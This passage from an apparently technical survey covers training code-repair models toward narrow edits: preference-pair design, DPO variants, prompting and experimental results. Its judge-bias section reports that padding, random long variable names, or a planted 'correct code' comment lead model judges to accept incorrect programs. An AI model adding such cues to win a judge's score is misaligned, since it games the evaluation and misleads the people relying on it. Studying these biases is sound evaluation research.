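Even when both patches work, other differences between them, such as authorship, can correlate with the label. In RECAP's preference pairs, a human developer wrote every chosen patch and a model wrote every rejected one, so a preference for human style would fit the data as well as a preference for small patches. Zhu and colleagues' pairs don't have this problem, because the same model wrote both responses.

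The chosen and rejected responses also need the same layout, because a difference in layout can reveal the label. RECAP's SFT targets begin with a reasoning trace where Gemini-3-Flash explains how to get from the sweeping patch to the concise one. If a rejected response contained such a trace and the chosen one did not, the model could tell them apart without using the code.

The inputs have a related problem, because GPT-5.2 classified developer patches as concise, padded those patches, and wrote the extensive patches from scratch. If it tends to pad in a recognizable way, RECAP may learn to remove only that style of padding. If it classifies some kind of excess as normal, it may leave that excess in the targets and fail to add it to the inputs. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this process may introduce noise. They rely partly on the other two data sources to limit it, and they evaluated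 RECAP on patches from real repair systems.

If rejected patches usually contain new comments and chosen ones rarely do, the model can learn never to write a comment, even where the project expects one. Zhu and colleagues' distance measure ignores comments and formatting, so neither lowers a candidate's rank. Rejected patches may still contain more comments, because a model that rewrites a function often comments it as well. A developer can check by counting how often comments appear in chosen and rejected patches, and can add pairs in which the chosen patch contains a comment that the request asked for.

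Wu and colleagues went further and removed pairs that differed only superficially. They started with about 104,000 samples. Simple rules removed about 20,000, including those where the rejected version's differing lines were all comments and those where the two programs had the same syntactic structure. GPT-4o then discarded pairs that differed only in formatting, comments, variable names or whitespace, which left 59,302. This filtering makes sense for teaching correctness, but for teaching narrow edits it would discard useful examples, since renaming a variable is an unrequested change that a reviewer still has to read. It is better to keep such pairs but limit their share of the dataset.

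Another of Wu and colleagues' techniques would carry over more directly. Two versions of a program share most of their tokens, but the ordinary DPO loss lowers the probability of the whole rejected response, including the parts that are fine. Wu and colleagues changed the loss so that, in the rejected version, it counts only the lines that differ from the preferred one. If a narrow fix were preferred over a padded one, those lines would mostly be the padding.

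Length can also mislead the model. Sweeping patches usually make responses longer, so the model may learn only to write less. When it returns the whole function instead of a diff, Patch A takes five lines, while a version that replaces the body with `return sum(x)` takes two but changes more of the original. A pair with A chosen and `return sum(x)` rejected rewards the smaller edit even though the response is longer.

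Finally, a model can memorize the repairs for a few kinds of bug. To test for this, Zhu and colleagues trained models on 14 kinds and also evaluated them on 20 others, where SFT on known repairs did much worse. One of the 20 is the bug in `total`, an off-by-one error in `range(len(x))`, but the 14 training kinds include other off-by-one errors in `range`, so success on that one would show only modest generalization. Varying the number of planted bugs from one to ten also helps, because the model can't succeed by always changing a single line. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues) also plants bugs to create a diverse set of buggy programs, but it trains with a reward computed from the edits instead of preference pairs.

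### A complete pair for `total`

The `ValueError` check in Patch B changes what the function does, so Patch B is not the best rejected response for a pair about edit size. The version below leaves out that check and keeps the other unnecessary edits.

**Request:** "`total([1, 2, 3])` returns 3 instead of 6. Please fix it." The model also receives the original function and its two tests.

**Chosen response:**

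```diff
 def total(x):
     s = 0
-    for i in range(len(x) - 1):
+    for i in range(len(x)):
         s += x[i]
     return s
```

**Rejected response:**

```diff
 def total(x):
-    s = 0
-    for i in range(len(x) - 1):
-        s += x[i]
-    return s
+    if len(x) == 0:
+        return 0
+    result = 0
+    for index in range(len(x)):
+        value = x[index]
+        result = result + value
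+    return result
```

Both patches pass the two tests, return the same sum for any list of numbers and raise a `TypeError` for `None`. Neither contains a comment, and both use the same diff format. The chosen patch changes 2 lines and has a consistency rate of 0.80, while the rejected one changes 11 and has a rate of 0.125. The remaining differences are the redundant check, the new names and the extra variable, which the label should discourage.

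Ideally, the same model should write both responses. A developer could sample them as Zhu and colleagues did, or have a model add the excess to the chosen patch and then run the checks above.

### Pairs in which the larger patch wins

A dataset made only of pairs like this one would still teach the model a bad rule, to always change as little as possible, because the smaller patch wins every time. Zhu and colleagues' preference pairs all favor the smaller patch, and so do RECAP's. RECAP's as-is examples discourage needless cutting, but they are in the SFT data, and none of its preference pairs has a rejected patch that is too small.

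The remedy is to add pairs in which the larger patch is the right answer. The cases from the previous section supply several.

| Request | Chosen | Rejected | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| "`total([1, 2, 3])` returns 3 instead of 6" | Correct the range (2 changed lines) | Same fix with a rewritten body (11) | Avoid unneeded edits |
| "The monthly report ignores the last day" | Correct `total`, `average` and `highest` (6) | Correct `total` only (2) | Finish the task |
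| "`invoice([1, 2, 3])` returns 3 instead of 6" | Correct `total` and remove the workaround from `receipt` (4) | Copy the workaround into `invoice` (2) | Fix the cause |
| "Clean this up", for the corrected `total` | Replace the body with `return sum(x)` (5) | Add a one-line description (1) | Do what the request covers |

Developers can automatically generate pairs like the monthly report example. They plant several bugs in a program, so they know the repair for each. Leaving out one repair produces a smaller patch that should fail the tests. The complete repair is the chosen response and the partial one is the rejected response. Because the larger patch is also the correct one, these pairs deliberately bring back the confound between size and correctness, to teach the model that correctness matters more than size.

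The other two counterexamples are harder to produce in bulk. The symptom fix for `invoice` passes a test of the reported list, so somebody has to know about the other callers or write tests for them. The "clean this up" example depends on a judgment about what the developer wanted.

No one has established how many such pairs a dataset needs. RECAP's 20% share of as-is examples is the nearest precedent, but Luo and colleagues did not test other proportions. A developer can check for problems by evaluating each kind of pair separately. If the model ranks pairs from the first row of the table correctly but fails on those from the second, it has learned to prefer small patches whether or not they complete the task.

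## What training on these pairs achieves

Three research groups have trained models on pairs like these, with very different results. In AdaPatcher, Dai and colleagues' repair system, preference training hardly changed how much code the fixes preserved. Zhu and colleagues got much smaller edits for the kinds of bug in their training data, but much of that advantage disappeared on other kinds. In RECAP, which shortens finished patches, Luo and colleagues found that preference training raised the number of resolved issues by a fifth.

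### A penalty that protects the chosen patch

The plain DPO loss can fall even as the chosen patch becomes less likely. If training halves patch A's probability and cuts patch B's to an eighth of its original value, the loss falls to 0.63 at a β of 0.1, the same value as in the earlier example where A's probability doubled.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected responses on a test set was lower after DPO than before. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, the lost probability moves to responses outside the pair, as Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO*. For `total`, such a response could be a harmless variant of patch A or a patch that leaves the bug in place.

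To prevent this, Dai and colleagues used DPO-Positive (DPOP), a variant that Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024. It subtracts a penalty *g* inside the loss:

$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-) - g(y^+)\big)\right]
$$

$$
r(y) = \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(y\mid q)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid q)}, \qquad
g(y^+) = \lambda \max\left(0,\ \log\frac{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid q)}{P_\theta(y^+\mid q)}\right)
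$$

If the chosen patch is at least as likely under the model being trained as under the frozen model, *g* is zero and the loss is the plain DPO loss. Otherwise, *g* grows as the patch's probability falls. Dai and colleagues set β to 0.1 and λ to 5. In the example above, A's probability has halved, so *g* is 5 × log 2, or about 3.47, and the loss rises to 3.36 instead of falling to 0.63. In the version that Cho and colleagues analyze, β also multiplies *g*, so the loss would rise only to 0.80.

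The penalty discourages the model from making A less likely but doesn't push it to make A more likely. Cho and colleagues show that the loss can still approach its minimum if the rejected response's probability goes to zero. A model that wrote A 40% of the time and B 10% of the time could stop writing B, still write A 40% of the time, and shift B's 10% to any other patch.

A common alternative adds an SFT loss on the chosen response, which does raise its probability. But at typical settings, the SFT term pushes on the chosen response at least ten times as hard as the DPO term, according to Cho and colleagues' calculation, so much of the training is ordinary SFT.

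### How the output format changes what a label teaches

Some models answer with the complete function, while others write search-and-replace blocks, which give the lines to find and their replacements. The table shows how many lines of code each format needs for four working versions of `total`. The counts exclude the markers around a block and any unchanged lines that the model quotes for context.

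| Version | Complete function | Search-and-replace block |
|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 5 | 2 |
| Same fix with `s` and `i` renamed | 5 | 8 |
| Body replaced with `return sum(x)` | 2 | 5 |
| Patch B | 10 | 13 |

Suppose patch A is chosen over the renamed version. If the model returns complete functions, both responses have five lines, so the pair provides no training signal about length. If it returns search-and-replace blocks, patch A is a quarter as long as the renamed version, so training on the pair also favors shorter responses.

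A model that learns to write short blocks will usually make small edits, as intended, but it may also learn to leave out necessary ones. All of this is inferred from line counts, since none of the three groups trained on the same pairs in both formats. AdaPatcher and the models that Zhu and colleagues trained return complete code, while RECAP writes search-and-replace blocks, so the format may explain part of the difference in their results.

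The format also affects how often the edits work. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write the same edits in several formats and averaged its pass rate over five test sets. Complete code reached 57.1%. A format that locates each edit by quoting at least three lines of context reached 54.4%, and a minimal diff with line numbers only 14.1%, because the model often got the numbers wrong. The best format, which rewrites whole functions within a longer file and switches to complete code when that is shorter, reached 58.0%. These were SFT experiments, so they don't show how format interacts with preference labels.

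### Small gains for a model that writes its own fixes

AdaPatcher uses CodeLlama-Instruct-7B to write fixes. Dai and colleagues first trained the model with SFT on programmers' own corrections, then with DPOP on pairs of its own outputs. They tested it with and without the DPOP step on 1,668 buggy contest programs.

| | Accuracy | Consistency | Consistency, programs over 20 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
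| Without preference training | 32.07% | 56.78% | 44.43% |
| With preference training | 31.95% | 57.18% | 46.32% |

The drop in accuracy amounts to two programs. The share of outputs that broke a test the buggy program had passed rose from 16.73% to 16.97%, an increase of four programs. Consistency improved by only 0.40 percentage points overall, and without confidence intervals it is hard to rule out chance. The 1.89-point gain on longer programs is more convincing, and it makes sense because a model that rewrites a long program has more correct code to disturb.

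Marking the suspicious lines helped AdaPatcher more than preference training did. When Dai and colleagues trained the fix-writing model without these marks, consistency fell by 2.79 points and accuracy by 3.90. When they used GPT-4o instead of CodeLlama to mark the lines, consistency rose from 57.18% to 62.22%, more than ten times the gain from preference training.

Yang and colleagues compared AdaPatcher with their own method, PAFT, which needs no preference pairs. PAFT is a form of SFT that matches the tokens of the buggy and corrected code and doubles the loss weight of the tokens they share, so the model learns to copy what should stay. They tested both methods with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on Defects4J. The edit distances are in characters, and the last three columns cover only patches that passed the tests.

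| Training | Pass rate | Mean edit distance | Median edit distance | Mean consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 142.9 | 113.0 | 70.7% |
| Standard SFT | 6.1% | 93.5 | 73.5 | 70.6% |
| AdaPatcher | 5.9% | 112.4 | 61.0 | 79.3% |
| PAFT | 10.1% | 80.7 | 42.0 | 76.3% |

PAFT fixed more bugs with smaller edits, but AdaPatcher preserved more whole lines. The two measures can disagree because consistency, the line-based measure, treats a slightly altered line and a completely rewritten one alike, while edit distance counts every changed character. When the measures conflicted, reviewers' choices matched edit distance better, which favors PAFT. But the comparison doesn't isolate the value of preference pairs, because it is between complete systems and AdaPatcher also has a separate bug-marking stage. Each method also fixed a different set of bugs, which makes the averages less comparable.

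### Familiar bugs, new bugs and general coding ability

Zhu and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by training the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in four ways on programs with planted bugs. They used SFT on the known repairs, SFT on the model's own smallest passing repairs (rejection-sampled SFT), DPO on their preference pairs, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new repairs during training and receives a reward, similar to the one Ke and colleagues use, for passing the tests with a small edit.

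The two test sets each had 400 programs, one with the familiar kinds of bug and the other with new kinds. The researchers also ran the trained models on LiveCodeBench, a general coding benchmark on which the original model scored 32.6%.

| Training | Familiar bugs: pass rate | Familiar bugs: excess | New bugs: pass rate | New bugs: excess | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on known repairs | 93.2% | 0.002 | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
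| Rejection-sampled SFT | 78.2% | 0.100 | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 75.2% | 0.021 | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 0.046 | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

A model trained with SFT on known repairs looked almost perfect on familiar bugs, but it fixed fewer than half of the programs with new ones. Its tiny excess on the new bugs is misleading because that figure covers only repairs that passed. The model had mostly learned to reverse particular kinds of damage.

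Rejection-sampled SFT and DPO drew on the same candidates, so comparing them gives some idea of what the rejected example adds. On familiar bugs, DPO's excess was 0.021, about a fifth of SFT's 0.100, but its pass rate was three points lower. On new bugs, DPO's excess was 0.092 and SFT's was 0.107, so only a little of what the DPO model had learned about making narrow edits carried over. Reinforcement learning had nearly the same excess on both sets.

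Reinforcement learning's advantage could have come partly from sampling 16 repairs per program instead of the eight used for the DPO pairs. To check this, Zhu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with eight, and on new bugs the excess was 0.030 and the pass rate was 76.3%. They suggest that learning from the model's current outputs generalizes better than learning from pairs collected in advance.

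All three methods that train on fixed examples also weakened the model's general coding ability. Its LiveCodeBench score fell by 4.6 points with DPO, 6.9 with rejection-sampled SFT and 14.9 with SFT on known repairs, but rose by 0.6 with reinforcement learning. For a model that has to write new programs as well as repair old ones, a loss of 4.6 points may outweigh the benefit of smaller patches.

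This comparison leaves out the untrained model's results on the planted bugs, but a second one includes them. For the second, Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with exactly one bug per program and tested the models on functions from BigCodeBench, a different source, again with one bug each.

| Training | Pass rate | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.089 |
| SFT on known repairs | 39.0% | −0.001 |
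| Rejection-sampled SFT | 75.8% | 0.061 |
| DPO | 64.0% | 0.013 |
| Reinforcement learning | 75.3% | 0.024 |

Here DPO reduced the excess by 85%, but the pass rate dropped by 10.5 points, possibly because both patches in every pair work. The pairs therefore reward small edits and never penalize a patch for failing to fix the bug, so a model trained on them may learn to change too little. Adding pairs in which an incomplete repair loses to a complete one might prevent this, but Zhu and colleagues did not try it.

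They tested AdaPatcher's penalty (DPOP) on their own pairs. On new bugs, DPOP had a lower excess than plain DPO (0.064 against 0.092) but also a lower pass rate (71.8% against 78.7%). When they trained a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter) instead of the whole model, DPOP had a pass rate of 78.3% and an excess of 0.082, close to plain DPO on the whole model. In these runs, protecting the chosen patch's probability did not clearly improve the trade-off between edit size and pass rate.

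### Large gains for a model that shortens finished patches

Luo and colleagues built RECAP by training Qwen-3.5-27B with SFT and then plain DPO. They gave it patches from four repair systems for the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, along with each issue and the relevant code. The table shows how many issues the patches resolved before and after RECAP shortened them. The last row gives the average number of changed lines relative to the developers' patches.

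| Patches from | Original | Untrained model | SFT only | SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 254 | 260 | 255 | 258 |
| SWE-agent | 333 | 291 | 273 | 357 |
| Moatless | 354 | 304 | 280 | 350 |
| OpenHands | 359 | 317 | 295 | 363 |
| Average resolved | 325 | 293 | 276 | 332 |
| Average changed lines | +242% | +37% | +15% | +4% |

After SFT, the model produced shorter patches but often removed code that the fix needed. These patches resolved 276 issues on average, 49 fewer than the originals and 17 fewer than the untrained model's versions. DPO raised the average to 332 and made the patches even smaller.

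DPO seems to have made the model better at choosing what to cut, as well as more willing to keep extra code. On SWE-agent's patches, the version with DPO kept more code than the version with SFT alone (+25% against +11%). But on OpenHands' patches, the size fell from +44% to −3% while the number of resolved issues rose by 68.

The averages also combine gains and losses. Across the four systems, the final model repaired 121 failing patches and broke 93 working ones. Luo and colleagues argue that removing unneeded edits can repair a patch because some of those edits were making the tests fail. RECAP may also repair patches by giving a second model a chance to fix the bug. Both effects would raise the number of resolved issues, but only the first is a benefit of smaller patches.

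If tests are available, RECAP can run them and keep the original patch whenever the shortened one fails. This raised the average to 354 resolved issues, with patches 19% larger than the developers'. But RECAP chose between patches using the same tests that determined whether an issue counted as resolved, so the gain should be smaller for a team with weaker tests.

Smaller models benefited less from the same training. With the 14-billion-parameter Mistral 3, the shortened patches resolved about as many issues as the originals and had 34% more changed lines than the developers' patches. With Gemma 4 4B, they resolved four fewer issues on average and had 46% more changed lines.

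### Why the effect of preference training varies so much

AdaPatcher's headline gain of 0.40 points is in preserved code, while RECAP's headline gain of 56 issues is in working patches. RECAP's preference training also reduced average patch size from +15% to +4%, a much smaller change than the untrained model's drop from +242% to +37%.

The models also had different faults when preference training began. Dai and colleagues had already trained AdaPatcher on corrections that stayed close to the buggy program, because their similarity filter removed most of the others. AdaPatcher's remaining difficulty was finding and fixing the bug, which pairs about edit size don't help much with. In RECAP, SFT had taught the model to cut too much, a new fault that preference training could correct.

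Shortening a patch is also easier than writing one, because the input often contains a working fix and the model mainly has to decide what to keep. Luo and colleagues gave AdaPatcher the same issues and code without the existing patches, and it resolved between 50 and 89 fewer issues than the four repair systems had. But its designers built it for short programs rather than whole repositories, so the difficulty of writing a patch explains only part of the gap.

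The rejected patches probably matter most. Many of RECAP's may have been broken as well as oversized, and such pairs train a model to keep the fix while cutting unnecessary changes. Because the SFT model wrote the rejected patches, training on them also targets mistakes it actually makes. In the pairs that Zhu and colleagues built, both patches worked, so the training signal was almost entirely about size. This fits their finding that DPO made edits much smaller but did not make them work more often on familiar bugs.

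New examples of good patches could also explain RECAP's results, because the DPO preference pairs came from 411 issues that were not in the SFT data. Luo and colleagues did not continue SFT on the developer-written patches from those pairs alone, which would have shown how much the rejected patches contributed. A cleaner experiment would train the same model separately on two sets of pairs with identical chosen patches, where the rejected patches pass the tests in one set and fail them in the other.

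### Asking for a smaller patch instead

Before collecting thousands of pairs, a developer can ask the model to leave the rest of the code alone. In the 400-function test by Zhu and colleagues, adding this request to the prompt cut the average excess editing by about a third. The excess fell in all 50 combinations of model and setting, and the pass rate rose in 40. Models that over-edited most usually improved the most. GPT-5.5's excess at high reasoning fell from 0.299 to 0.159, while that of Claude Opus 4.7 at the same setting, which was already low, fell from 0.075 to 0.059. There were exceptions, such as one version of Qwen3 235B, whose excess fell only from 0.304 to 0.296.

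Stronger wording worked better. Zhu and colleagues tried four instructions on Qwen3-14B:

| Added instruction | Pass rate | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Locate the bug, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Stay within a three-line budget | 79.3% | 0.024 |

Asking for the smallest possible patch reduced the excess by 72% without lowering the pass rate. DPO reduced the excess by 85% in the one-bug experiment, but with a much lower pass rate, although that experiment used a smaller model with different training and test programs. The three-line budget suits this benchmark unusually well because no planted bug needs changes to more than two lines. On ordinary requests, a fixed budget would rule out many correct patches, including the four-line fix for `invoice`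 and `receipt`.

Asking a model for a minimal change doesn't always make its edits much smaller. When Yang and colleagues added "with the minimal change" to the request in tests of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on Defects4J, the pass rate rose from 5.8% to 8.3%, but the mean edit distance also rose, from 142.9 to 148.6, and the median fell only from 113.0 to 104.5. The additional bugs that the model fixed may have needed larger edits, which could explain part of this result. It is also a small, older model that may follow such instructions less reliably.

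Prompting a general model to shorten a finished patch is riskier than training one for the task. Luo and colleagues prompted Claude 4.5 Sonnet to shorten patches from four systems, giving it the same inputs as RECAP. The shortened patches were only 1% to 42% larger than the developers' own, but they resolved 29 to 44 fewer issues per system than the originals. RECAP made the patches smaller still and lost at most four resolved issues per system. Training on patch-shortening examples was clearly worthwhile here, since a much stronger general model could not match RECAP with a prompt alone.

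### Why the survey of repair systems found no benefit

Zhu and colleagues changed only one clause in the 400-function test, so that clause probably caused the difference they found. The survey of 28 repair systems seems to contradict this result, because systems that explicitly asked the model for small changes did not produce smaller patches on average than systems that didn't. But the surveyed systems also differed in their models, their tools and the way they revised patches.

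An instruction can reduce patch size in every system that uses it and still show no benefit when those systems are compared with the rest. Suppose one group of systems would write patches three times the size of the developers' own, so their builders add an instruction that cuts the size by a third. Their patches are now twice the developers' size. If the remaining systems write patches of that size without any instruction, the two groups look identical. The survey doesn't show whether builders chose their prompts this way.

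Other results in the survey suggest that differences between the systems affect patch size. Systems with only implicit guidance on size had the smallest patches, at +50%, and it is hard to see why a hint would work so much better than a direct request. Patch size also varied with how the systems selected code for the model to read, from +73% for those that organized it by program structure to +300% for those that used a fixed window of text.

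The instruction may also be less effective in a coding agent than in a single request. An agent works through many steps, and its prompt may also tell it to write tests or scripts that reproduce the bug. Luo and colleagues counted those files as part of the patch, while Zhu and colleagues measured only the body of one function. Running the same agent on the same issues with and without the instruction would show how much of the effect remains.

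## Length and thoroughness bias in judges of code

A model judge's scores may depend on things unrelated to the request. For targeted patches, the main worry is that a judge scores a patch higher for being larger. Most of the evidence comes from judges of prose answers or whole programs, and the results vary by model.

### Three things a judge may reward

Suppose a judge compares patch A, the one-line fix for `total`, with each of these alternatives:

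| Alternative to patch A | What it adds | Bias if the judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| Patch A with three paragraphs about off-by-one errors | Explanation | Length bias, for text |
| The 11-line rewrite that returns the same results | Code | Length bias, for code |
| Patch A with a new `ValueError` for `None` | A check nobody requested | Thoroughness bias |

One judge can have some of these biases and not others. It might mark down long explanations but still give credit for the `None` check, which takes only two lines. Patch B adds both code and a new check, so a preference for it would not show whether the judge rewarded the extra code or the check.

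A preference for the longer response is a bias only if the extra material doesn't make the response better. If the project expects a test with every fix, a judge should prefer the patch that includes one.

### Longer explanations

Saito and colleagues reported in 2023 that judges favored longer answers. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, reports that Singhal and colleagues found a similar effect in training on human feedback, where much of the rise in reward came from longer responses. The training data are one likely cause. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that the chosen responses in preference datasets tend to be longer than the rejected ones. A model that learns to predict people's choices can therefore use length as a shortcut.

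Newer tests show no single direction. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models 50 pairs of answers to general questions. One answer in each pair was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, with more elaboration but no new facts. An unbiased judge should call a tie. Soumik scored each judge with

$$
b = P(\text{prefers the longer answer}) - P(\text{prefers the shorter answer})
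$$

which is 1 for a judge that always picks the longer answer, −1 for one that always picks the shorter, and 0 for one with no preference. The last column converts the score into pairs.

| Judge | Score *b* | Pairs won by the longer answer minus pairs won by the shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −2 |
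| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | −6 |

Llama's margin of 22 pairs is hard to attribute to chance, but Claude's margin of six is small for a sample of 50. The order of the answers explains little of either margin. When both answers were identical, no judge's preference for one position exceeded 0.04.

A score near zero or below may mean that the judge gave no credit for the expansion because it added nothing, or that the judge cannot recognize a more complete answer. To find out which, Soumik added 25 pairs in which one answer was comprehensive and the other was the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges chose the longer answer, which was the better one in these pairs, in 88% to 100% of cases. Claude chose it in 96%, so its slight preference for shorter answers in the other test was not a general bias against length.

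The truncated answers can't show whether Llama and the two Gemini models are biased toward length, because a judge that simply favors length would also choose the complete answer. The evidence of bias comes from the expanded answers, and it assumes that the expansions were no better than the originals. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote those expansions, so judges might react differently to padding by people or other models.

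Formatting affected the judges' choices more than length did. Soumik also gave the judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown with headings and bullet points. The preference for markdown was between +0.40 and +0.76 for four of the judges and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Claude's preference was +0.68, even though it slightly favored shorter answers. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. If a judge reads the model's explanation along with the patch, bullet points may affect the score more than length does.

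Reward models, which developers train to predict people's preferences as a single score, vary in a similar way. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared short and long versions of correct answers to math questions. An older reward model, based on DeBERTa, scored the long versions higher, but some newer ones overcorrected and scored them lower.

In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), model judges and people scored the same answers to questions about code repositories, although the answers were prose rather than code. The gap between their scores correlated only weakly with answer length (r = 0.179), which accounted for about 3% of the variation in the gap. The models were stricter than people at every length, by 4.85 points for answers under 100 words, 1.16 for medium answers and 3.06 for those over 300 words, so the gap didn't change steadily with length.

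People often prefer more detail, particularly in answers to open-ended questions. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) gives this as a reason to doubt that a good score should have no correlation with length. A request for a code change sets a clearer limit, because a reviewer has to read anything added beyond the request.

### Added code that does nothing

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested how padding in the code itself affects judges. They took 200 programming contest problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, and removed all comments. The judge saw the problem and one program, and decided whether the program was correct without tests or a reference solution.

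The researchers then padded the programs without changing their output, either by inserting a function that the program never calls or by replacing each variable name with 24 random letters. In Python, the unused function made the average program about 64% longer. The table shows the share of Python programs that each judge accepted as correct. For incorrect programs, Moon and colleagues published the share that each judge rejected, so the figures here are 100% minus that share.

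| Judge | Correct programs: original | With unused function | With long names | Incorrect programs: original | With unused function | With long names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 77.7% | 87.3% | 36.9% | 32.8% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% | 81.6% | 84.3% | 36.5% | 43.2% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% | 60.7% | 73.0% | 19.3% | 19.8% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% | 44.4% | 50.0% | 16.5% | 17.2% | 18.1% |

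The unused function led GPT-4o to accept fewer programs, both correct and incorrect, and Gemini to accept more of both, especially incorrect ones. Claude and Llama accepted fewer correct programs and slightly more incorrect ones, so they became less accurate but not clearly stricter or more lenient.

Long variable names had a more consistent effect, making all four judges more lenient. In a follow-up with Gemini, random two-letter names raised acceptance above the level for the original programs, and longer names raised it further. This matters for patches because renaming variables is a common unrequested change. But the experiment did not test sensible renames, such as `s` to `result`, which are very different from random strings.

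More padding also made Gemini more lenient. With eight unused functions added, the programs were about six times as long as the originals, and Gemini accepted 89.3% of the correct ones and 53.4% of the incorrect ones. The gap between those rates, which measures how well Gemini distinguishes correct programs from incorrect ones, fell from 43 percentage points to 36. Even when Gemini was asked to write test cases before giving its verdict, a single unused function raised its acceptance of incorrect programs by about five points.

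Moon and colleagues acknowledge that an unused function makes a program both longer and seemingly more complex, so their results can't separate the two effects. All of these judges are also at least a year and a half old. The bigger limitation for patches is that the judge had no earlier version of the program to compare against, so it couldn't detect that the unused function had been added. In a diff, the function would stand out as new code unrelated to the request.

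### Extra work that looks diligent

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) changed only what the judge was told about the code. They used 5,352 pairs from the benchmark CodeJudgeBench, each with one correct and one incorrect candidate. Of these, 2,409 were bug repairs, 2,103 were new programs and 840 were unit tests. The judges were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and a GPT model.

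In each condition, the prompt included a short note describing the two candidates. The verbosity note called the first "an extended, highly detailed response" and the second concise. The note didn't make either candidate longer, so the condition tests how judges react to a claim about length rather than to length itself.

All three judges chose a candidate less often when it was labeled "extended." On repairs, labeling the first candidate this way lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's accuracy from 67.4% to 51.2% when that candidate was correct, and raised it from 49.3% to 61.7% when that candidate was incorrect.

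Other notes, which described the first candidate as careful work, had the opposite effect. The table shows how often each judge chose the first candidate on the repair task. The figures for the Qwen models are averaged over both orders of each pair, and those for the GPT model cover only pairs in which the first candidate was correct.

| Note about the first candidate | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Qwen3-4B | GPT model |
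|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 47% | 83% |
| Extended and highly detailed | 45% | 44% | 78% |
| Gives detailed step-by-step reasoning | 73% | 56% | 91% |
| Refined for clarity and correctness | 84% | 58% | 93% |

The same judge can therefore penalize code for a claim that it is long and favor code for a claim that it is careful. A judge that passes a test for length bias may still have thoroughness bias, which is a reason to test for it separately. The evidence is limited, though, because Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict on only about 42% of the repair cases. A judge could also fairly prefer a candidate whose note promises correctness if it could trust the note, but here the note was false half the time.

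Similar claims can appear in comments inside the code. When Moon and colleagues inserted the comment "correct code" at the top of their programs, GPT-4o's acceptance of incorrect Python programs rose from 36.9% to 49.0%, and Llama's rose from 16.5% to 41.9%. For every judge in the table above, this comment raised the acceptance of incorrect programs more than adding an unused function did. A comment such as "handles all edge cases" might help a patch in the same way.

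These experiments concern claims about the work, so they don't show whether a judge gives credit for a real but unrequested check, such as the one for `None`. The available evidence is indirect and comes from judges' objections to correct code. If a judge rejects a working patch because it lacks something extra, a model trained on the judge's scores will learn to add it.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort. In 27 of the 315 reviews of the 35 correct patches, the model wrongly rejected the patch. Most of these rejections were for behavior that the developers' own fix shares, so the models required more than the developers had thought necessary. Such demands were rare, however,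 and the prompt limited rejections to unmet requirements and functional defects that matter.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) also found that judges sometimes rejected correct code for reasons unrelated to whether it worked, but this was one of the less common causes of wrong rejections.

Some demands that look excessive are justified. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), model reviewers rejected programs labeled "correct" 195 times. A later check showed that the program was defective in all but 58 of those cases. Anyone who measures thoroughness bias by counting wrong rejections should first check that the rejected code works.

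Models can recognize unneeded work when asked about it directly. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) used GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to explain why some working patches were longer than the developers' fixes. Both models cited wordy code in around 60% of the patches, work outside the request in 50% to 65%, and excessive defensive checks in 20% to 30%.

Zhu and colleagues have stronger evidence of this kind, because they gave GPT-5.5 the minimal repair alongside each repair it checked for over-editing. It applied no over-editing label to 98.3% of the repairs that were no larger than the minimal one, and at least one label to 97.9% of those that were much larger. But a judge that can spot excess when asked directly may still ignore or reward it in an overall score, and in practice judges rarely have a minimal repair for comparison.

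### Defects that a judge misses in a large diff

A judge with no preference for size could also score large patches higher if it finds a smaller share of their defects. Suppose half of the small patches and half of the large ones are broken, and the judge accepts every working patch. If it catches 80% of the broken small patches but only 40% of the broken large ones, it will accept 60% of all small patches and 80% of all large ones.

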